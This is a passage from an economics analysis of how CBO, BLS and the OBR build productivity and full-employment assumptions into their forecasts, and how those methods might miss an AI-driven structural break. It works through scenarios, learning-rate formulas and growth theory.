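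The 0.1 points also could not reflect any AI model released in 2026. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, found that investment in data centres had climbed sharply, AI use was growing quickly, and prices had risen for inputs such as memory chips. They also found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, and they attributed the recent pickup in productivity mostly to causes that predate generative AI, though other economists dispute this. So far, evidence from after the cut-off supports higher investment more clearly than higher TFP. Investment and TFP enter CBO's equation separately, so a new data centre raises capital services as soon as firms use it, even if TFP never changes.

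### The OBR's judgement

British productivity growth slowed abruptly around the financial crisis of 2008 and has stayed slow, so the OBR has two very different averages to choose from. In March 2025 it assumed that growth would rise to about 1.25 percent a year by 2029. Soft Machines' *Why productivity growth is important* (2025) puts this roughly halfway between the rates before and after the slowdown. In City AM's *UK economy nearly a third smaller thanks to 'catastrophically bad' productivity slowdown* (2024), David Miles, a member of the committee that runs the OBR, explained an earlier forecast by saying that the previous 15 years had been so bad that "more likely than not, things will be a bit better".

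This is trend projection, but the choice of trend depends heavily on judgement. In October 2025, Thwaites and Christensen noted in *Trend setters* that the OBR had not significantly changed its judgement in eight years. The OBR made a significant change that November. Its briefing paper *Forecasting productivity* (2025), published with the November forecast, reviews British and international experience and sets out a central forecast with alternative scenarios. Moore, in *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*, reported that the new central path has trend productivity growing by 0.7 percent in 2026, 0.8 percent in 2027 and 2028, 0.9 percent in 2029 and 1.0 percent in 2030.

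The OBR published two productivity scenarios in March 2025. In one, the recent weakness lasts and productivity grows by only 0.3 percent a year. In the other, the weakness is a cyclical dip and growth jumps to 1.2 percent in 2025 as productivity catches up. Both scenarios concern whether Britain will recover from its slump, and neither has productivity growing faster than it did before 2008, when growth must have been about 2 percent a year if 1.25 percent is the halfway point.

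The OBR estimates that AI could add up to 0.8 percentage points to productivity growth over the next decade, according to AllMind's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour*, a summary of press coverage. The OBR calls the effect highly uncertain and expects most of it in the second half of the decade. Its upper figure is eight times the 0.1 percentage points that CBO assumes, but CBO's figure is a central estimate, so the two agencies may disagree by much less.

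The OBR and CBO seem to disagree about timing, since the OBR expects AI to matter most in the years when CBO projects weaker growth. If AI added 0.8 percentage points to British productivity growth in each of the last five years of the decade, productivity would end up 4 percent higher, and its trend growth would be nearly double the 1.0 percent projected for 2030. CBO projects that US potential growth will slow from 2.1 percent a year in 2026–30 to 1.8 percent in 2031–36 because output per worker will grow more slowly.

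Most of the British gain would also come too late to affect the Budget calculations. When the OBR published its briefing paper, its forecast stopped at the end of the decade. Its October 2026 forecast runs to 2031–32, which covers only a year or so of the second half of that ten-year period.

### A worked example

Suppose an agency projects growth of 1.8 percent a year for ten years. Output would rise by 19.5 percent (1.018¹⁰ ≈ 1.195). If growth instead doubled to 3.6 percent from the fourth year, output would rise by 35 percent (1.018³ × 1.036⁷ ≈ 1.351). The economy would then end the decade about 13 percent larger than projected (1.351 / 1.195 ≈ 1.13).

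One official forecast comes close to a doubling of growth. The Trump administration expects growth of 3.0 percent a year, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*. Ten years at that rate would raise output by 34 percent.

The table shows how much each of several departures from growth of 1.8 percent a year would add to output after ten years. CBO's baseline already includes the agency's assumption about AI.

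| Departure | Extra output after ten years (percent) |
|---|---|
| CBO's AI assumption: 0.1 points every year | 1 |
| Social Security Trustees' fast-productivity case: 0.3 points every year | 3 |
| OBR's upper AI estimate: 0.8 points in years six to ten | 4 |
| OBR's half-point test, continued for ten years | 5 |
| Administration's forecast: 3.0 percent growth every year | 12 |
| Growth doubles from the fourth year | 13 |

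The Trustees' 2025 report assumed that labour productivity would eventually grow by 1.63 percent a year, with 1.93 percent in the more favourable case and 1.33 percent in the less favourable one. At those rates, the favourable case would take about 42 years to get 13 percent ahead of the central one. The OBR tests a larger difference, half a percentage point a year, but its forecast covers only five years. In the example, two years of fast growth would fall within those five years and leave output 3.6 percent above the baseline, compared with 2.5 percent in the OBR's test.

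CBO's range is wider, with a two-thirds chance that nominal GDP (GDP not adjusted for prices) will grow by an average of 2.7 to 5.1 percent a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. Growth at the top of that range would make nominal GDP about 15 percent larger in 2036 than growth at the midpoint would. If the doubling came in 2030 and prices followed the projected path, nominal growth would average about 4.9 percent a year, just inside the range.

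A 13 percent miss therefore falls within CBO's published uncertainty range, at least on this measure. That offers little reassurance, because much of the range reflects uncertainty about inflation, which affects the budget differently from extra real output. The 12-year average also hides how fast the economy is growing at the end of the period. By 2036 the economy in the example is growing twice as fast as the baseline, and if both rates continued, the gap would reach 35 percent ten years later.

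A single year of fast growth would give little warning of a break. CBO's range for 2026 reaches 3.9 percent. If its ranges for later years were about as wide, growth of 3.6 percent would fall inside each year's range, and only several such years in a row would stand out.

### What a trend can and can't represent

Productivity statistics are volatile and agencies revise them, so using a long average helps forecasters avoid many false alarms. If TFP growth ran 2.5 percentage points above normal for one year and CBO weighted all 25 years equally, its trend would rise by 0.1 percentage points, the same amount it has allowed for AI.

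A short boom shows the benefit of a long average more clearly. Suppose TFP growth runs 1 percentage point above normal for three years and then drops back. At the end of the boom, the 25-year average is 0.12 points too high, and a forecaster who uses it will overstate output ten years later by about 1 percent. A forecaster who assumes the boom will continue will overstate it by about 10 percent. If the boom did continue, the second forecaster would be right and the first would understate output by about 9 percent.

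Other failures come from the form of the equation, and more data won't fix them. One concerns growth that leads to further growth. CBO's equation includes some of this feedback, through capital. If TFP rises once by 1 percent, output rises by 1 percent, and firms that invest a steady share of their output gradually build 1 percent more capital. With a capital weight of 0.3, that capital adds 0.3 percent to output, which leads to more capital and another 0.09 percent, and so on. The rounds shrink quickly, and the total increase is about 1.43 percent. With a weight of 0.7, the total would be 3.3 percent. With a weight of 1, the rounds would never shrink, and a single improvement would raise growth permanently. Some economists worry that AI could move the economy toward a weight of 1 by letting capital do work that now needs people.

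The same loop could run through research. If AI systems do research, higher output pays for more computing power, which produces more research, which raises TFP and output again. If TFP growth started at 0.8 percent and rose by a fifth each year, it would reach 4.1 percent in the tenth year, well above any average of past growth. Betz notes that CBO adjusts TFP growth for changes in research investment. That adjustment covers a one-off increase in research, but it captures the loop only if analysts also let faster growth raise the adjustment itself.

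The fixed weights cause the other failure. If firms pay workers what their last hour of work adds to output, a Cobb-Douglas equation with a capital weight of 0.3 gives labour 70 percent of income however much capital the economy accumulates. If TFP grows by 0.8 percent a year, hours stay flat, and a data-centre boom raises capital services by 8 percent a year, the equation projects output growth of 3.2 percent. If automation had raised capital's true weight to 0.5, output would grow by 4.8 percent and labour would receive 50 percent of income.

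CBO would capture some of this growth. The extra 1.6 points would show up in the data as TFP, because TFP is the growth that labour and capital don't explain, and would slowly enter the 25-year average. The agency would end up with a better estimate of output but the wrong explanation for it, which would matter for the budget because wages and profits are taxed differently. CBO's review of its own forecasting record (CBO 2023) lists the decline in the labour share and changes in productivity trends among the sources of past errors.

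A more general equation, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, lets the shares of income going to capital and workers change as capital becomes more plentiful. *The Finnish Potential Output*, a study meant to improve the European Commission's method, found statistical evidence for replacing Cobb-Douglas with it. The CES function also requires a measure of how easily firms can replace workers with capital. Forecasters estimate this from past data, and if AI makes the replacement much easier, an estimate from the years before AI will be too low.

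## Why the projections return to full employment

Forecasters use productivity trends to project how much each worker will produce. To project the whole economy's output, they also need to estimate how many people will be working, which depends partly on unemployment in, say, 2035. CBO, BLS and the OBR all assume that unemployment will return to a normal rate, whatever it is today. This assumption is the full-employment anchor. Economists define full employment as the lowest unemployment rate an economy can sustain without inflation rising. That rate is above zero because some people are always between jobs or looking for their first one.

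### CBO, BLS and the OBR

CBO projects that unemployment will fall from 4.6 percent in 2026 to 4.2 percent from 2032 on. The 4.2 percent is its noncyclical rate, the unemployment that would remain without swings in total spending. The agency's job figures follow from this rate and the projected size of the workforce. CBO's *By the Numbers* (2026) shows employers adding 105,000 jobs a month in 2026 and 45,000 a month from 2031 to 2036, because CBO expects the workforce to barely grow. The 45,000 figure would be the same whether AI eliminated no jobs in the 2030s or 5 million, as long as CBO still expected 4.2 percent unemployment and the same number of people in the workforce.

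BLS assumes full employment only in the target year, when it sets employment roughly equal to the labour force minus the frictionally unemployed, who are briefly between jobs. It therefore never projects an overall surplus of workers.

The OBR normally begins a forecast by estimating the output gap, according to its *Potential output and the output gap*. The OBR's *Labour market* explains that forecasters then divide the gap among unemployment, participation, hours and productivity, and generally assume that each gradually returns to its trend. In October 2026, the OBR estimated that output was just over 1 percent below potential and projected that the gap would close by 2031. It expects unemployment to peak just above 5 percent in mid-2027 and then fall to 4.1 percent.

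### Estimating normal unemployment

Nobody can observe the normal rate, so each agency has to infer it. Kling, then CBO's research director, described its method in *Approaches to Estimating the Noncyclical Rate of Unemployment* (2023). CBO estimates that unemployment was at its normal rate in the last quarter of 2005. It divides the labour force into 516 groups by sex, education, age and race, and assumes that each group's normal rate has not changed since. The overall normal rate then changes only when the groups' shares of the labour force change.

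Suppose the normal unemployment rate is 8 percent for workers without a degree and 3 percent for those with one. If half the labour force has a degree, the overall rate is 5.5 percent. If that share rises to 70 percent, the overall rate falls to 4.5 percent, even though neither group's rate has changed. This is how CBO can put normal unemployment at 4.2 percent today when actual unemployment was about 5 percent at the end of 2005.

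This method can't account for a technology that makes work harder to find for one of the groups. Kling's presentation puts the trend unemployment rate at 3.6 percent for people aged 25 to 54 with at least some college education, who make up about a third of the labour force. If AI permanently doubled that rate, normal unemployment for the whole labour force would rise by about 1.2 percentage points. The estimate based on 2005 wouldn't change, and forecasters who relied on it would attribute the extra unemployment to a temporary shortage of demand.

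Forecasters could override the estimate of the noncyclical unemployment rate. According to a note on the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED series *Noncyclical Rate of Unemployment (NROU)*, CBO has at times adjusted its short-term rate for structural causes. CBO was also testing another method when Kling spoke. It uses 16 groups and four quarters in which the labour market seemed to be in balance, the latest in early 2017, and lets each group's trend drift for reasons other than demographics. That method could detect an effect of AI, but only after economists had identified a more recent quarter in which the market was in balance.

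The OBR relies more openly on judgement. It estimates the equilibrium rate, its name for normal unemployment, from past trends, recent labour market developments and new policies.

Agencies do revise these rates, though in recent decades CBO has mostly revised its rate downwards. CEPR (2015), from the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington, tracked successive CBO estimates of the normal rate for the end of 2015, which fell from 5.5 percent to 5.05 percent as unemployment kept dropping without setting off inflation. In 2018, when unemployment was 3.8 percent, CBO expected it to rise to about 4.8 percent in the long run, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Releases New Economic Projections*. CBO's long-run figure is now 4.2 percent, about 0.6 percentage points lower than eight years ago.

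### The case for assuming recovery

A recession will probably occur in the next ten years, but nobody can predict which year. A forecaster who guesses 2031 when the recession comes in 2033 will be wrong about both years, so BLS leaves the business cycle out of its projections. CBO has allowed for recessions without dating them by setting output in the second half of the ten years about half a percent below potential on average, which matches the long-term average gap.

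Another reason to expect recovery is that pay and prices tend to rise more slowly when unemployment is high, so central banks can cut interest rates, and households and firms then spend more. The OBR gave this reason in March 2026 for expecting the output gap to close, citing the recent easing of monetary policy.

History supports the assumption too. In 1900, about four in ten American workers were on farms. Fewer than two in a hundred are today, and unemployment is under 5 percent. The clerical automation that Leontief and Duchin studied in the 1980s didn't lead to mass unemployment either. Faster productivity growth may even lower the normal rate of unemployment. *A Changing Natural Rate of Unemployment*, a Congressional Research Service paper, lists unexpectedly rapid productivity growth among the possible reasons that the rate fell in the 1990s. When productivity rises faster than workers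 expect, firms can give ordinary pay rises without raising prices, so lower unemployment is less likely to cause inflation.

Given the historical record, an agency that assumed permanent mass unemployment would be making a much bolder forecast than one that assumed recovery. But displaced farm workers moved into factories and offices that needed people. Interest rate cuts can raise total spending, but they can't ensure that firms hire people to meet the extra demand if AI could also do the new work. The historical record is strong evidence about technologies that replaced some kinds of work, but weaker evidence about one that might also replace much of the work displaced people would otherwise move into.

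### Where the displaced workers go

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, of whom 30 are clerks, 20 are carers and 50 are builders. Over ten years AI lets 15 clerks do the work of 30, and nothing else changes. Producing the old output now takes 85 people. A forecaster who assumes full employment still has to project 100 jobs, so they add 15 jobs for carers and builders. The table divides the added jobs in proportion to each occupation's size.

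| | Clerks | Carers | Builders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 30 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Needed for the old output | 15 | 20 | 50 | 85 |
| Projection with full employment | 15 | 24 | 61 | 100 |

The numbers of carers and builders each grow by 21 percent, although the forecaster has found no reason for people to buy more care or buildings. BLS's spending equations would divide the 15 jobs more sensibly, but total spending would still have to be high enough to employ everyone.

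In this economy, employing everyone means selling about 18 percent more than before, because 100 people can now make what would once have taken 118. That could happen if wages are the only cost and firms pass on the whole saving, because prices would then fall by 15 percent on average and the same total spending would buy 18 percent more. But if firms keep their prices and take the saving as profit, the same spending buys only the old output, which 85 people can produce. Even keeping spending at that level requires the owners to spend all of their extra profit. To re-employ the other 15 people, someone has to spend more, perhaps because interest rates fall, the government runs a larger deficit or firms build more data centres. The projection includes the return to full employment that one of these would have to produce, but doesn't specify any of them.

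The same thing would happen with BLS's published figures. If its analysts tripled the projected loss of 752,100 office and administrative support jobs but left the labour force projection unchanged, projected total employment in 2035 would still be 176.2 million, and other occupations would gain 1.5 million more jobs than BLS now projects.

### Pay and the labour share

Alongside full employment, agencies usually assume that pay grows roughly in line with productivity, and therefore that the labour share stays roughly stable. The labour share is hourly pay divided by the value of output per hour, so it doesn't change if both grow by 1.5 percent a year. If productivity grows by 3 percent a year and real pay by 1 percent, a labour share of 60 percent falls to about 49 percent in ten years.

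The OBR bases its medium-term earnings forecast mainly on productivity and inflation, but British pay and productivity have often diverged. The figures below for past periods come from the OBR's March 2026 outlook, which measures pay as its cost to employers relative to the prices they charge.

| Period | Output per hour (yearly growth, percent) | Real pay per hour (yearly growth, percent) | Change in profits' share of GDP (percentage points) |
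|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2007 | 2.1 | 3.2 | −2.8 |
| 2008–2019 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +1.8 |
| 2020–2025 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.8 |

For 2026 to 2030, the same forecast has productivity growing by 0.9 percent a year and pay by 0.7 percent, as firms rebuild their profits. This departs slightly from the usual assumption. The table gives that assumption some support, since the movements in the profit share partly cancelled out over nearly three decades.

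AI could make pay lag behind productivity for longer, and the full-employment anchor makes forecasters more likely to miss this. In its October forecast, the OBR expects a loose labour market to weaken workers' bargaining power and help firms rebuild profits. If displaced workers stayed unemployed, the market would stay loose, and pay would probably continue to lag. A forecaster who wrongly assumed full employment would then overstate both the number of people earning wages and their average pay. Fewer earners and lower pay would both hurt the British public finances, because labour income is the most heavily taxed part of the economy.

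### Late, partial and hidden failures to recover

Suppose all 15 unemployed clerks find work, but it takes them eight years. A ten-year projection based on a faster recovery would be right that unemployment returns to its normal rate but wrong about when. It could still be accurate for its final year while missing years of lost wages and extra benefit payments.

The OBR has already postponed its forecast recovery twice. In November 2025, it expected the output gap to close around the end of 2028. In March 2026 it expected this in mid-2029, and in October by 2031. Its estimate of equilibrium unemployment stayed at 4.1 percent throughout. The OBR attributed the delays first to a weak economy and then to higher energy prices and interest rates. These explanations are plausible and have little to do with AI, but the forecasts would slip in the same way if equilibrium unemployment had risen and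 the forecasters hadn't yet recognised it.

If some of the clerks never find work but keep looking, the normal unemployment rate itself is higher. The agency can't correct its projection by postponing the recovery, because unemployment won't return to the old rate. It has to raise its estimate of the normal rate, and the usual evidence for doing so is that inflation doesn't fall even though unemployment is high. That evidence takes time to appear in the data, and AI could delay it further by lowering firms' costs and so holding down inflation.

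The anchor can also fail while unemployment looks normal. Statisticians count people as unemployed only if they are available for work and either looking for it or waiting for an employer to recall them. If displaced clerks retire early or stop looking, they leave the labour force and the unemployment rate falls. CBO expects participation, the share of people aged 16 and over who are in the labour force, to decline from 62.5 percent in 2025 to 61.9 percent in 2036 because the population is ageing. With participation at 62 percent and unemployment at 4.2 percent, about 59.4 of every 100 adults have jobs. If participation fell to 59 percent while unemployment stayed at 4.2 percent, as forecast, only 56.5 would have jobs, almost 5 percent fewer than projected.

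### The OBR's unemployment scenarios

In March 2026, the OBR's central forecast had unemployment peaking at 5⅓ percent and returning to 4.1 percent in 2030. The OBR thought the recent rise was probably cyclical but saw some evidence that part of it might be lasting, and it said the effects of AI and higher employment costs were not yet clear. It also published four alternative scenarios. Two keep the central forecast's normal rate of unemployment but change the path of recovery, and the other two raise the normal rate to 5.5 percent.

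| Scenario | Unemployment | Real GDP at the end of the forecast | Change in yearly borrowing (average) | Change in debt, 2030–31 (percent of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster recovery | 4.1 percent by 2027–28 | Unchanged | −£16 billion | About −3 |
| Deeper downturn | Peaks at 6.8 percent, then 4.1 percent by 2030–31 | Unchanged | +£20 billion | Over +4 |
| Technological displacement | Normal rate rises to 5.5 percent | Unchanged | +£9 billion | +1.3 |
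| Higher labour costs | Normal rate rises to 5.5 percent | Lower | +£15 billion | +3.5 |

In the technological displacement scenario, new technology replaces some workers and raises the productivity of the rest by just enough to keep GDP on its original path. Pay doesn't rise with productivity, so the labour share falls and profits grow. Tax receipts are £6 billion a year lower because the Treasury loses more in personal taxes and VAT than it gains in corporation tax, and welfare spending is £3 billion a year higher. The scenario departs from the anchor by changing the normal unemployment rate, the link between pay and productivity, and the labour share together, as would probably happen in practice.

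The shock in this scenario is also small. The normal unemployment rate rises from 4.1 to 5.5 percent, which is far below the 8.4 percent that Britain reached after the financial crisis. It is barely above the 5⅓ percent peak in the central forecast, so unemployment in effect stays about where it was already heading. Productivity has to be only about 1.5 percent higher to offset the increase, which is roughly a year and a half of the growth that the OBR already expects. The OBR says that higher lasting unemployment would probably also come with more people leaving the labour force, which the scenarios leave out.

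The scenario is also pessimistic in assuming that the new technology adds no output. If AI raised GDP as well as unemployment, tax receipts might hold up better. The deeper downturn still costs more than twice as much as displacement, even though unemployment returns to normal and output ends up where the central forecast put it. Lower earnings during the downturn keep tax receipts down for years afterwards, so a late recovery can do more damage to a five-year budget than a modest rise in the normal unemployment rate.

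### Whether users adjust the assumption

Defenders of the assumption that the economy returns to full employment can say that it is a published convention and that anyone who doubts it can change it. BLS advises readers to focus more on the direction and relative size of changes than on exact numbers. The OBR considers its analysis of uncertainty as important for policymakers as its central forecast.

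Professional forecasters make their own assumption about the equilibrium unemployment rate. The average outside forecast in August 2026 put British unemployment at 4.9 percent in 2030, while the OBR put it at 4.3 percent in October. The OBR thinks this difference, about 220,000 people, probably reflects different views of the equilibrium rate.

Governments have less freedom to do this, because the OBR judges the fiscal mandate on its central forecast. In October the OBR kept the equilibrium unemployment rate in that forecast at 4.1 percent and referred readers to the March scenarios. The Chancellor's £15 billion margin is a sort of adjustment, since it leaves room for forecast errors. It would cover the £9 billion average cost of technological displacement, but the higher labour costs scenario would use all of it. The comparison is rough, because the scenarios measure changes in total borrowing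 from the March forecast, while the mandate covers only day-to-day spending.

State workforce agencies in the US base their projections on BLS's, so they also assume full employment. An agency could easily lower total employment to allow for higher unemployment. If unemployment in 2035 were 4 percentage points higher than BLS assumes, the country would have roughly 7 million fewer jobs than projected, enough to cancel the 5.9 million that BLS expects the economy to add over the decade. Dividing that loss among occupations is much harder. Cutting every occupation by 4 percent would assume that AI had displaced nurses and clerks at the same rate. To do better, an agency would have to estimate which of the expected new jobs depend on spending by people who have lost their old ones.

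## What theory says about forecasting through a structural break

Most forecasting models pull their projections back toward a past average, and the assumed return to full employment is one example. This usually improves a forecast, because ordinary years tend to follow unusual ones. After a structural break, it makes forecasts worse until someone changes the average.

### Shifts in averages

Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, list seven possible sources of forecast error, including poor data, badly chosen equations and relationships that change over time. They conclude that the "key culprit" is the location shift, a change in the average around which a quantity moves. A change in how strongly one quantity responds to another, called a slope, often does a forecast little harm.

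A small invented example shows the difference. Suppose growth has averaged 1.5 percent a year, and half of any surprise carries over into the following year. A forecaster then uses this equation:

next year's growth = 1.5 + 0.5 × (this year's growth − 1.5)

After a good year of 2.5 percent, the forecast is 2.0 percent. If the slope changes so that surprises no longer carry over, but the average stays at 1.5 percent, that forecast is too high. After a weak year of 0.5 percent, the forecast of 1.0 percent is too low. The errors are larger than they used to be, but they roughly cancel out.

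If the average jumps to 4 percent instead, the errors stop cancelling. With growth at 4 percent, the equation gives 2.75 percent for the next year, 2.1 for the year after and about 1.6 for the fifth year. Every forecast is too low, and those for later years are further off because they fall back toward the old average of 1.5 percent. If growth is still 4 percent a year later, the forecaster gets the same numbers again.

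*Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR* (Castle, Hendry and Martinez, 2026) uses a one-equation model of this kind as a stand-in for the OBR's much larger one. It attributes the OBR's long series of productivity forecasts that were too high to the pull toward an old trend. Adding equations doesn't remove the problem. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, finds the same weakness in most standard model types, including those without an explicit equilibrium. A large model can also be slower to repair, because one shift may change many of its equations at once.

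Whether a change counts as a break depends partly on the model. Clements and Hendry point out that an equation that already allowed its average to change on the right date would have no break. Agencies try something like this when they add a judgement about the future, such as CBO's 0.1 points for AI, but they have to guess the size and date of the change.

Castle and colleagues recommend using the average of the previous two years instead. This forecast catches up within about two years of a break, but it also projects that every two-year boom or slump will continue.

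### Learning a new trend

Most forecasters revise their trend a little each year. A simple formula describes this:

new trend estimate = old estimate + k × (observed growth − old estimate)

The learning rate, k, is the share of each year's surprise that the forecaster treats as permanent. Suppose k is 0.1 and true growth jumps from 1.5 to 4 percent. In the first year the surprise is 2.5 points, so the forecaster's estimate of growth rises by 0.25 points, to 1.75 percent. The estimate reaches 2.2 percent after three years, 2.5 after five and 3.1 after ten. A forecaster who used the estimate from year five to project the next decade would put output at the end of that decade about 13 percent too low.

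The learning rate of 0.1 is realistic. In *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004) applied the formula to the US productivity figures available each January. They compared the results with the trends that CBO, the president's economic advisers and a survey of professional forecasters were publishing at the time. Their main version, with a k of 0.115, tracked the published estimates closely in the 1990s and reasonably well in the 1970s. A k of about 0.10 fitted the professional forecasters' estimates best. The forecasters may not have used the formula, but their varied methods produced much the same results.

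Forecasters recognized the 1990s productivity acceleration late, partly because the early data didn't show it. The first published figure for productivity growth in 1996 was 0.7 percent, and by January 1999 revisions had raised it to 2.5 percent. Even a forecaster with a perfect formula would have missed the start of the acceleration.

The right value of k depends on how much trends usually move compared with ordinary noise. For a trend that drifts a little each year, Edge and colleagues give the best value:

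k = (φ / 2) × (√(1 + 4/φ) − 1)

Here φ is the variance of the yearly changes in the trend divided by the variance of the noise. A k of 0.115 corresponds to a φ of about 0.015. If noise typically moves growth by 1.5 points a year, the trend typically moves by less than 0.2 points. A 2.5-point jump in the trend would be about 14 times the usual change, so a learning rate that suits ordinary drift is much too low for an abrupt break caused by AI.

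A higher learning rate makes the estimate less accurate when the true trend hasn't changed. The table uses the same jump from 1.5 to 4 percent. Its last column gives the typical error when there is no change in trend, assuming noise of 1.5 points a year.

| Method | After 3 years (percent) | After 5 years (percent) | After 10 years (percent) | Typical error from noise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
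| Plain 25-year average | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| k = 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| k = 0.22 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| k = 0.5 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| Plain 2-year average | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.1 |

An error of 0.9 percentage points in trend growth would make a projection of output ten years ahead wrong by about 9 percent, even in a decade with no structural break. In 2002, productivity growth was first published as 4.9 percent, when CBO's trend estimate was 2.2 percent. If k, the share of that gap added to the trend estimate, had been 0.1, the estimate would have risen to about 2.5 percent. With a k of 0.5, it would have risen above 3.5 percent.

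A forecaster doesn't have to keep k fixed, though. Three years of 4 percent growth would put the average surprise at nearly three times its margin of error, so anyone testing for a break could suspect one long before the formula caught up. But booms also last several years, and the growth figures for those three years might later be revised down. A forecaster deciding whether to raise k therefore has to judge why growth is high, which can't be determined from the growth figures alone.

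### The Lucas critique

The learning formula deals with a changed average, but a change in behaviour can also make the model's other relationships unreliable. Robert Lucas, a Chicago economist, argued in 1976 that relationships estimated from past data reflect decisions people made under the rules and expectations of the time, so they may not hold if either changes. The standard example is inflation and unemployment. In the 1960s, higher inflation went with lower unemployment, and some economists thought governments could choose a combination of the two. Once people came to expect inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and the trade-off faded.

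In Edge and colleagues' model of the US economy, the effects of a permanent rise in productivity growth depend on how quickly people recognise it. If they take years to notice, they treat the first good years as luck, employment and investment boom, and long-term interest rates rise slowly, much as happened in the late 1990s. If they recognise the change at once, interest rates jump, and employment and investment fall sharply. A forecaster who expected AI to repeat the 1990s boom would be assuming that firms and investors are as slow to recognise the change as they were then. This result comes from one fairly simple model, and instant recognition would be unusual, but many people now expect a productivity revolution, which few did in 1996.

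The critique also explains why a change in slope matters even when it doesn't affect the forecast: Clements and Hendry note that it could distort economic policy. Suppose past data show that cutting interest rates by 1 percentage point adds 500,000 jobs, because firms that sell more hire more. If firms met part of the extra demand with AI, the same cut might add only 200,000. A projection that assumed no change in interest rates could still be accurate, but an estimate of the effect of a rate cut would be 2.5 times the true figure. Forecasters rely on rate cuts to bring the economy back to full employment.

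### Hulten's theorem and small estimates

None of this shows that AI will cause a break. One economic argument that it won't starts from a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. It gives the effect on the whole economy of a productivity gain in one industry:

growth in the economy's TFP = sum over industries of (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × (industry's TFP growth)

If an industry's sales equal 4 percent of GDP and its productivity rises by 10 percent, the economy's productivity rises by 0.4 percent. The formula weights each industry by its sales as a share of GDP, not by its own contribution to GDP, because a saving in one industry also makes its customers' products cheaper. The weights therefore add up to more than 1. In the two-industry example of office services and computing, each industry sold $142.9 million in an economy with a GDP of $200 million, so each had a weight of 0.71.

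The theorem holds because, in an efficient economy, the price of a product measures what a little more of it is worth. A small saving frees inputs worth exactly their market price, and moving them around afterwards adds almost nothing.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies a version of this to tasks instead of industries, so the gain in productivity is the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average saving on those tasks. He estimates that firms will be able to use AI profitably for only about 5 percent of tasks within ten years, according to MIT Sloan, his university's business school. He puts the resulting gain in TFP at no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, which implies an average saving of about 13 percent on the affected tasks. He estimates a GDP gain of about 1 percent, close to what CBO assumes for 2036.

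The formula can give a much larger answer with different inputs. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and estimated an extra 0.7 points of TFP growth a year, about ten times his figure. If AI could do 20 percent of tasks and cut the cost of each by 35 percent, the same multiplication would give a 7 percent gain in TFP over the decade. The share of tasks is the input most likely to have changed since Acemoglu's paper first appeared in 2024.

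### When the shock is large

Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, compare Walmart with electricity, each of which has sales of roughly 4 percent of US GDP. By Hulten's rule, the same percentage fall in productivity would reduce GDP equally in either case. In practice, a large fall would do more damage in electricity, because shoppers can go to other stores but almost everything in the economy needs power.

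The effect of a large productivity gain on total output depends on how easily buyers can switch between products, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 1, a product that gets cheaper keeps the same share of spending, and Hulten's rule holds for shocks of any size. Below 1, its share shrinks, so further improvements add less and less to total output. Above 1, its share grows. The next table shows the rise in total output when tasks that make up 10 percent of costs become more productive, assuming that workers and machines move freely to the other tasks.

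| Elasticity of substitution | Productivity up 10 percent | Productivity up tenfold | Unlimited productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 percent | 15 percent | 23 percent |
| 1 (Hulten's rule) | 1.0 percent | 26 percent | Unlimited |
| 2 | 1.0 percent | 90 percent | Unlimited |

The elasticity hardly matters for a 10 percent improvement, but for a tenfold one Hulten's rule can be badly wrong in either direction. A forecaster who expected an abrupt AI shock therefore couldn't use the rule to show that the shock would be modest.

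Baqaee and Farhi's evidence points mostly to elasticities of substitution below 1 between industries and above 1 between firms within an industry. When elasticities are low, each further gain in an industry adds less to total output, and each further loss subtracts more. They calculate that the oil shocks of the 1970s reduced world output by 0.61 percent, compared with 0.23 percent under Hulten's rule. Their work shows that the rule can fail, but not that AI would cause explosive growth. It suggests that large AI gains confined to a few industries would add less to output than the rule predicts, while a failure in something essential would reduce output by more. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of someone using a powerful AI to hack the financial system.

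### Weak links

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, bases his case for gradual change on this low elasticity. He calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the car and the computer. He argues that each of these innovations removed some weak links but left others.

Jones and Tonetti work out what would happen if AI did some tasks with unlimited productivity and the output of all the other tasks stayed the same:

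new GDP ÷ old GDP = (1 / (1 − s)) ^ (σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP that those tasks now account for, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Software is about 2 percent of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would make the economy only 2 percent richer. If AI did all the cognitive work that people now do, which makes up about a third of GDP, output would rise by about 18 percent at their preferred elasticity of 0.3. At 0.75, output would more than triple.

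The 18 percent rise in GDP assumes the other tasks stay fixed. If displaced workers moved into those tasks and raised their output by half, which is about the most they could do, GDP would rise by nearly 80 percent. The size of the gain from automation therefore depends heavily on the full-employment anchor, the assumption that displaced people find other work.

Even an 18 percent gain in output is modest only if it takes decades. If it came within ten years, it would put output further above the baseline than a doubling of growth from the fourth year would. The argument is also no reassurance about jobs, because in the same calculation AI does work for which employers now pay a third of GDP.

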